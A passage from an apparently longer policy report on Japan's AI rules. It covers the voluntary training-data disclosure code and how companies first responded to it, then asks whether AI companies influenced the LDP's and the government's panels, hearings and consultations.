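Both CODA and the newspaper association had asked for a right to find out whether a particular work was in the data. Under Principle 2 of the draft, a manga artist can ask only whether a company collected material from a particular site. If the company took her comic from a pirate site, it can truthfully answer "no" when she asks about her own website, and she would have to guess the pirate site's address to learn more.

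Rights holders nevertheless supported the code. CODA urgently asked for it, and the newspaper association called it an important step, while asking the government to consider legislation quickly if influential foreign companies did not improve. Some of the 2,161 public comments went further and called for the code to be compulsory, according to the officials' summary. *Shimbun Akahata* attacked the code, and Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the public was also sceptical because the code is not binding.

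Companies had the opposite worry. BSA argued that a public list of companies that accept the code would make it compulsory in practice, and that extra demands on lawful training would drive developers to other countries and leave models with less Japanese data. It wanted Principles 2 and 3 deleted. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, whose members include both AI and content companies, doubted that a company facing a lawsuit would volunteer evidence against itself. The August revision kept both principles but explicitly stated that the code has no legal force. BSA welcomed that statement and the revision's narrower definition of the companies covered.

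The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. It has no equivalent of Principles 2 and 3 of the Japanese code, as ABEJA and ten other AI companies complained to the panel. The code therefore calls for more detailed disclosure than the Act, but companies are not legally required to comply with it.

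### The first filings

*生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies filed on 26 October 2026, the day the government began accepting filings. Google published the outline that Principle 1 calls for but declined to answer individual enquiries. It said that its models do not store the original data or addresses, that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a given address, and that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security information. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, also declined, because it does not keep the addresses its training data came from.

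SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer, agreed to answer both rights holders and users within what it considers a reasonable range, depending on the records it has kept. Its filing weakens the claim that such answers are impossible. Google is right that nobody can read a list of websites out of a trained model, but the code concerns the data that went into the model. A company can keep records of what its crawlers collect, though searching them may be expensive. At the April hearing, the lawyer Okada, a panel member, had pressed BSA on whether answers were truly impossible or only difficult in some cases.

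Nobody will rule on whether Google's explanation is adequate, because the government office that receives the filings does not review them. Under the code, a company that claims technical impossibility has explained itself if it gives the necessary grounds. Another panel member, Fukui, had warned in April that large foreign companies might accept the code and then get by with formal explanations. He thought a minimal change in the law could make the code far more effective.

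On the day the government adopted the code, Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, said it would consider further measures "depending on the situation". In October the digital minister, Furukawa, said the government would follow up on the filings and update the code as needed.

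## Concerns about company influence on the policy

Creators' groups and software companies argued over the training-data code at the same hearing, but companies have had many more chances to speak to the people who write Japan's AI policy. Critics object more broadly that AI companies have closer access to the LDP and the government's panels than the people AI affects do, and that this tilts the policy in the companies' favour.

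It is easier to piece together the argument that companies influenced the policy than to find a critic who makes it. *Shimbun Akahata* came close when it accused the government of neglecting rights, as do creators who feel that their interests come second. But one of the clearest complaints about the policymaking process itself came from a business group. A company can also meet lawmakers often and still not get what it asks for, so its access needs to be assessed separately from its effect on policy.

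### Whom the party heard

An annex to the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* lists 26 meetings that the digital headquarters and its AI and web3 subcommittee held between October 2025 and April 2026. Company representatives spoke at 15 of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke on 29 October about responsible AI and the company's plans for the Japanese market. Google staff spoke at two meetings. The white paper quotes one of these speakers, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, on its first page. Other speakers came from NTT, Sakana AI, Palantir's Japanese arm, Visa and Honda's research company.

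People whom AI might harm had much less time with the lawmakers. One meeting dealt with creative work, on 16 April 2026, a week before the lawmakers met to finalise the paper. They heard from a copyright association, the publishing platform note and a coalition worried about AI-generated voices. For the meeting on jobs, they invited a University of Tokyo economist and the labour ministry, but no trade union. No consumer organisation is on the list.

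The count of 15 needs some qualification, because ministries and other public bodies also spoke at 15 meetings, and some of the companies were there to discuss payments or cryptocurrency. TikTok's Japanese arm came to report on Seedance 2.0, a video generator, and seems to have been answering for the product more than lobbying.

A bigger problem for the argument is that all these meetings took place after the Diet had passed the AI Promotion Act, so they cannot explain why the Act has no penalties. At the end of the meetings, the subcommittee asked the government to consider adding penalties.

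The annexes also name the seven members of the subcommittee's working group: a former head of the Digital Agency's staff, the law professor Naoto Ikegai, a think-tank researcher, three practising lawyers and the head of the AI company AVILEN. Ikegai and two of the lawyers, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, also sit on the government's 2026 working group. The party and the government therefore take advice from some of the same people, which makes it harder for outside views to reach either. But these three helped write the February 2024 concept paper for binding rules, so their membership of both groups is poor evidence that companies captured the process.

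### Who sat on the government's panels

Companies and business groups have also had more seats than consumers on the government's panels. The figures below come from the study group's member list, the minutes of a later expert panel (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要*, 2025), and 日本時事新聞's report on the 2026 working group.

| Panel | Academics | Lawyers | Companies and business groups | Public and international bodies | Consumer groups |
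|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study group, 2024–25 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI strategy expert panel, members present on 4 November 2025 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Working group on revising the Act, 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Yuka Kakinuma, from a national association of consumer advisers, held the one consumer seat on the study group. The business members came from NTT, Fujitsu, two technology associations and Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

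The 2026 working group has no consumer member, but it has the smallest share of business members of the three panels. George Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor, chairs it. The other members are Ikegai, the computer scientist Naoaki Okazaki, the lawyers Okada and Tonomura, Miho Naganuma of Keidanren, and Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA. Naganuma, who also works for the electronics company NEC, sat on all three panels.

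The study group's members had different views on regulation. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of the group's first meeting that August, leaves most speakers unnamed. One member described a stream of consumer complaints about investment scams and fake shops, and asked for legal controls and remedies. Another was worried about software that screens job applicants. A third wanted restraint in using hard law, but recalled that foreign companies lost interest in Japan's guidelines when they heard there were no penalties. This member thought the state might need to compel some disclosure.

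Members still disagreed about consumer and business interests on 26 December, when they met with ministers for half an hour to approve the draft interim report. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), one member asked for strict laws against fraud that put consumers' interests first. Another praised the draft for considering business and urged the government to listen to industry when it wrote the law. This member wanted Japan to rely on existing laws and guidelines, and to discuss hard law only for specific gaps in each industry.

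The Act is much closer to the second position. This is probably the best evidence of a tilt toward companies, but it is not strong. Nobody at the meeting objected to the draft, and fraud was already a crime. Habuka attributes the retreat from binding rules to political causes, including Trump's election and the LDP's loss of its majority, and these would also explain the result without any special influence by companies.

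Company executives have taken different positions. At the November 2025 meeting, Yohei Sadoshima, head of the creative agency Cork, told the expert panel that private companies could not settle the copyright problem in time and that the state had to consider how to deal with American and Chinese AI content. Naganuma preferred technical safeguards to regulation where safeguards could reduce a risk, and warned that obligations unique to Japan would raise costs.

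Several executives asked for measures that would help their own industry. Yosuke Okada proposed tax relief for small firms that adopt AI and support for growing AI developers. Kunihiro Tanaka, who runs the cloud company Sakura Internet, wanted the public sector to use more AI so that domestic suppliers would get business. If companies have influenced Japan's AI policy in their favor, that influence may be easier to find in subsidies and public contracts than in the lack of penalties.

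### What six companies asked for

The revision of the Act is the best recent test of whether companies influence the policy, because some of their requests are public and the government's outline followed within a week. On 11 November 2026, the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan). Officials had asked each company how it viewed serious risks such as cyberattacks, what it did about them and what rules it thought necessary.

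日本時事新聞 reported that the Cabinet Office published four submissions but withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. The missing OpenAI Japan submission is more important because OpenAI is one of the two developers the bill's drafters apparently had in mind.

Anthropic Japan argued that voluntary action by developers was not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The binding measures it listed included reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept the same model evaluation and the same report, and asked Japan to count companies' reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme, towards any legal reporting duty.

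Google was more wary, warning against a "rigid" approach and asking the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a system. It said any safety standards should cover all providers regardless of size or nationality, including those that release their models' weights for anyone to download.

SB Intuitions was mainly concerned about burdens on Japanese companies. It asked officials to request only the information they needed and to make sure foreign services faced the same rules.

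The outline of 18 November granted some of these requests:

| Request | Company | Outline a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only for the most advanced models | Anthropic Japan | Largely granted, through a capability test that officials have yet to define |
| A risk report every six months | Anthropic Japan | Not among the listed provisions |
| Reports and evaluations that count in several countries | Anthropic Japan | General aim of consistency with foreign rules |
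| No overlap with existing incident reporting | Google | Granted in principle |
| Incident reports only for serious harm that has actually occurred in Japan | Google | Not fully granted: officials could also seek information when serious harm is likely |
| Care with trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Granted in principle |
| Coverage of foreign services | SB Intuitions | Granted for services with a certain amount of use in Japan |

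### Why the overlap does not prove influence

Much of the scheme existed before the companies spoke at the public hearing. Officials presented a first draft of its four main provisions, including penalties, at the same meeting, and members of the working group had raised the problem of foreign providers two weeks earlier, on 28 October. Companies may have lobbied officials in private before then, but those parts of the draft cannot have come from the hearing.

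The companies also disagreed about the central question. Anthropic Japan wanted binding rules for advanced developers, while Google wanted few and flexible duties, so no law could have given both everything they asked for. Anthropic may still have had a commercial interest in binding rules, because a large developer that already writes safety reports for other governments can meet a similar Japanese duty at little cost and may gain if its rivals have to meet it too.

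Foreign law also explains some of the overlap. The working group cited the Californian and EU laws as background. Long before the hearing, Prime Minister Kishida had made international interoperability one of his four principles when he opened the debate in August 2024. Officials might have tried to avoid duplicate reports even if they had never met Google.

The hearing is most likely to have affected the passages on companies' burdens. The outline contains assurances about trade secrets, overlapping procedures and the costs of complying with several countries' laws, none of which were among the four provisions in the earlier draft. It is hard to say more than that because the working group considered the outline by circulating documents instead of meeting in person. To show influence, a critic would need something like successive drafts in which officials changed a provision after a particular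 company's request, with no other obvious reason.

Secrecy makes such evidence harder to find, and it extends beyond OpenAI's withheld submission. A separate official group is revising the list of risks in the AI Guidelines for Business, and officials withheld their briefing papers from the public at all three of its meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Companies may have good reasons to keep security details private, but the reason for withholding officials' explanations of a risk list is less clear.

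### Expertise and public consultation

The most natural defence of these meetings is that officials need companies' technical knowledge. A government cannot sensibly decide which models to cover, or judge what developers can do to stop misuse, without asking developers. The study group also heard from Google's policy staff in September 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). It is also only fair to hear from companies before imposing penalties on them.

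This is a good reason to invite AI companies, but it does not justify leaving others out. Hospitals and banks know things about cyberattacks that model developers do not, and consumer advisers hear about scams before most officials do. The six witnesses on 11 November included no one from these groups.

Hirai does not appear to have directly answered the charge of company influence. In its defense, the party published its list of speakers and advisers, so outsiders can count them.

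The government can also cite its public consultations. It took comments on the study group's draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. The Cabinet Office counted 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 organisations. Google, SoftBank and Fujitsu took part, but so did newspaper publishers, music rights holders, an animation association and the consumer advisers' association. People outside the panels could therefore put their views on record, but it is less clear whether they could change anything, since the final report came out only 12 days after the deadline.

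Later consultations were sometimes much shorter. On 23 June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the new national AI plan. It accepted that the law did not require a consultation, but asked for about a month because the plan would affect so many people. The cabinet adopted the plan three weeks later. The association had already made a similar complaint about official guidance on the responsible development and use of AI.

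The association wanted more influence for industry. It asked officials to hear widely from companies before changing the AI Promotion Act, and to rely mainly on self-regulation under guidelines. Its complaint suggests that not all businesses have easy access to policymakers, although the companies that met the party's lawmakers or testified in November had other ways to be heard. A short deadline is probably worse for consumer groups and individual artists, who are less likely to have policy staff to answer a long government draft within days.
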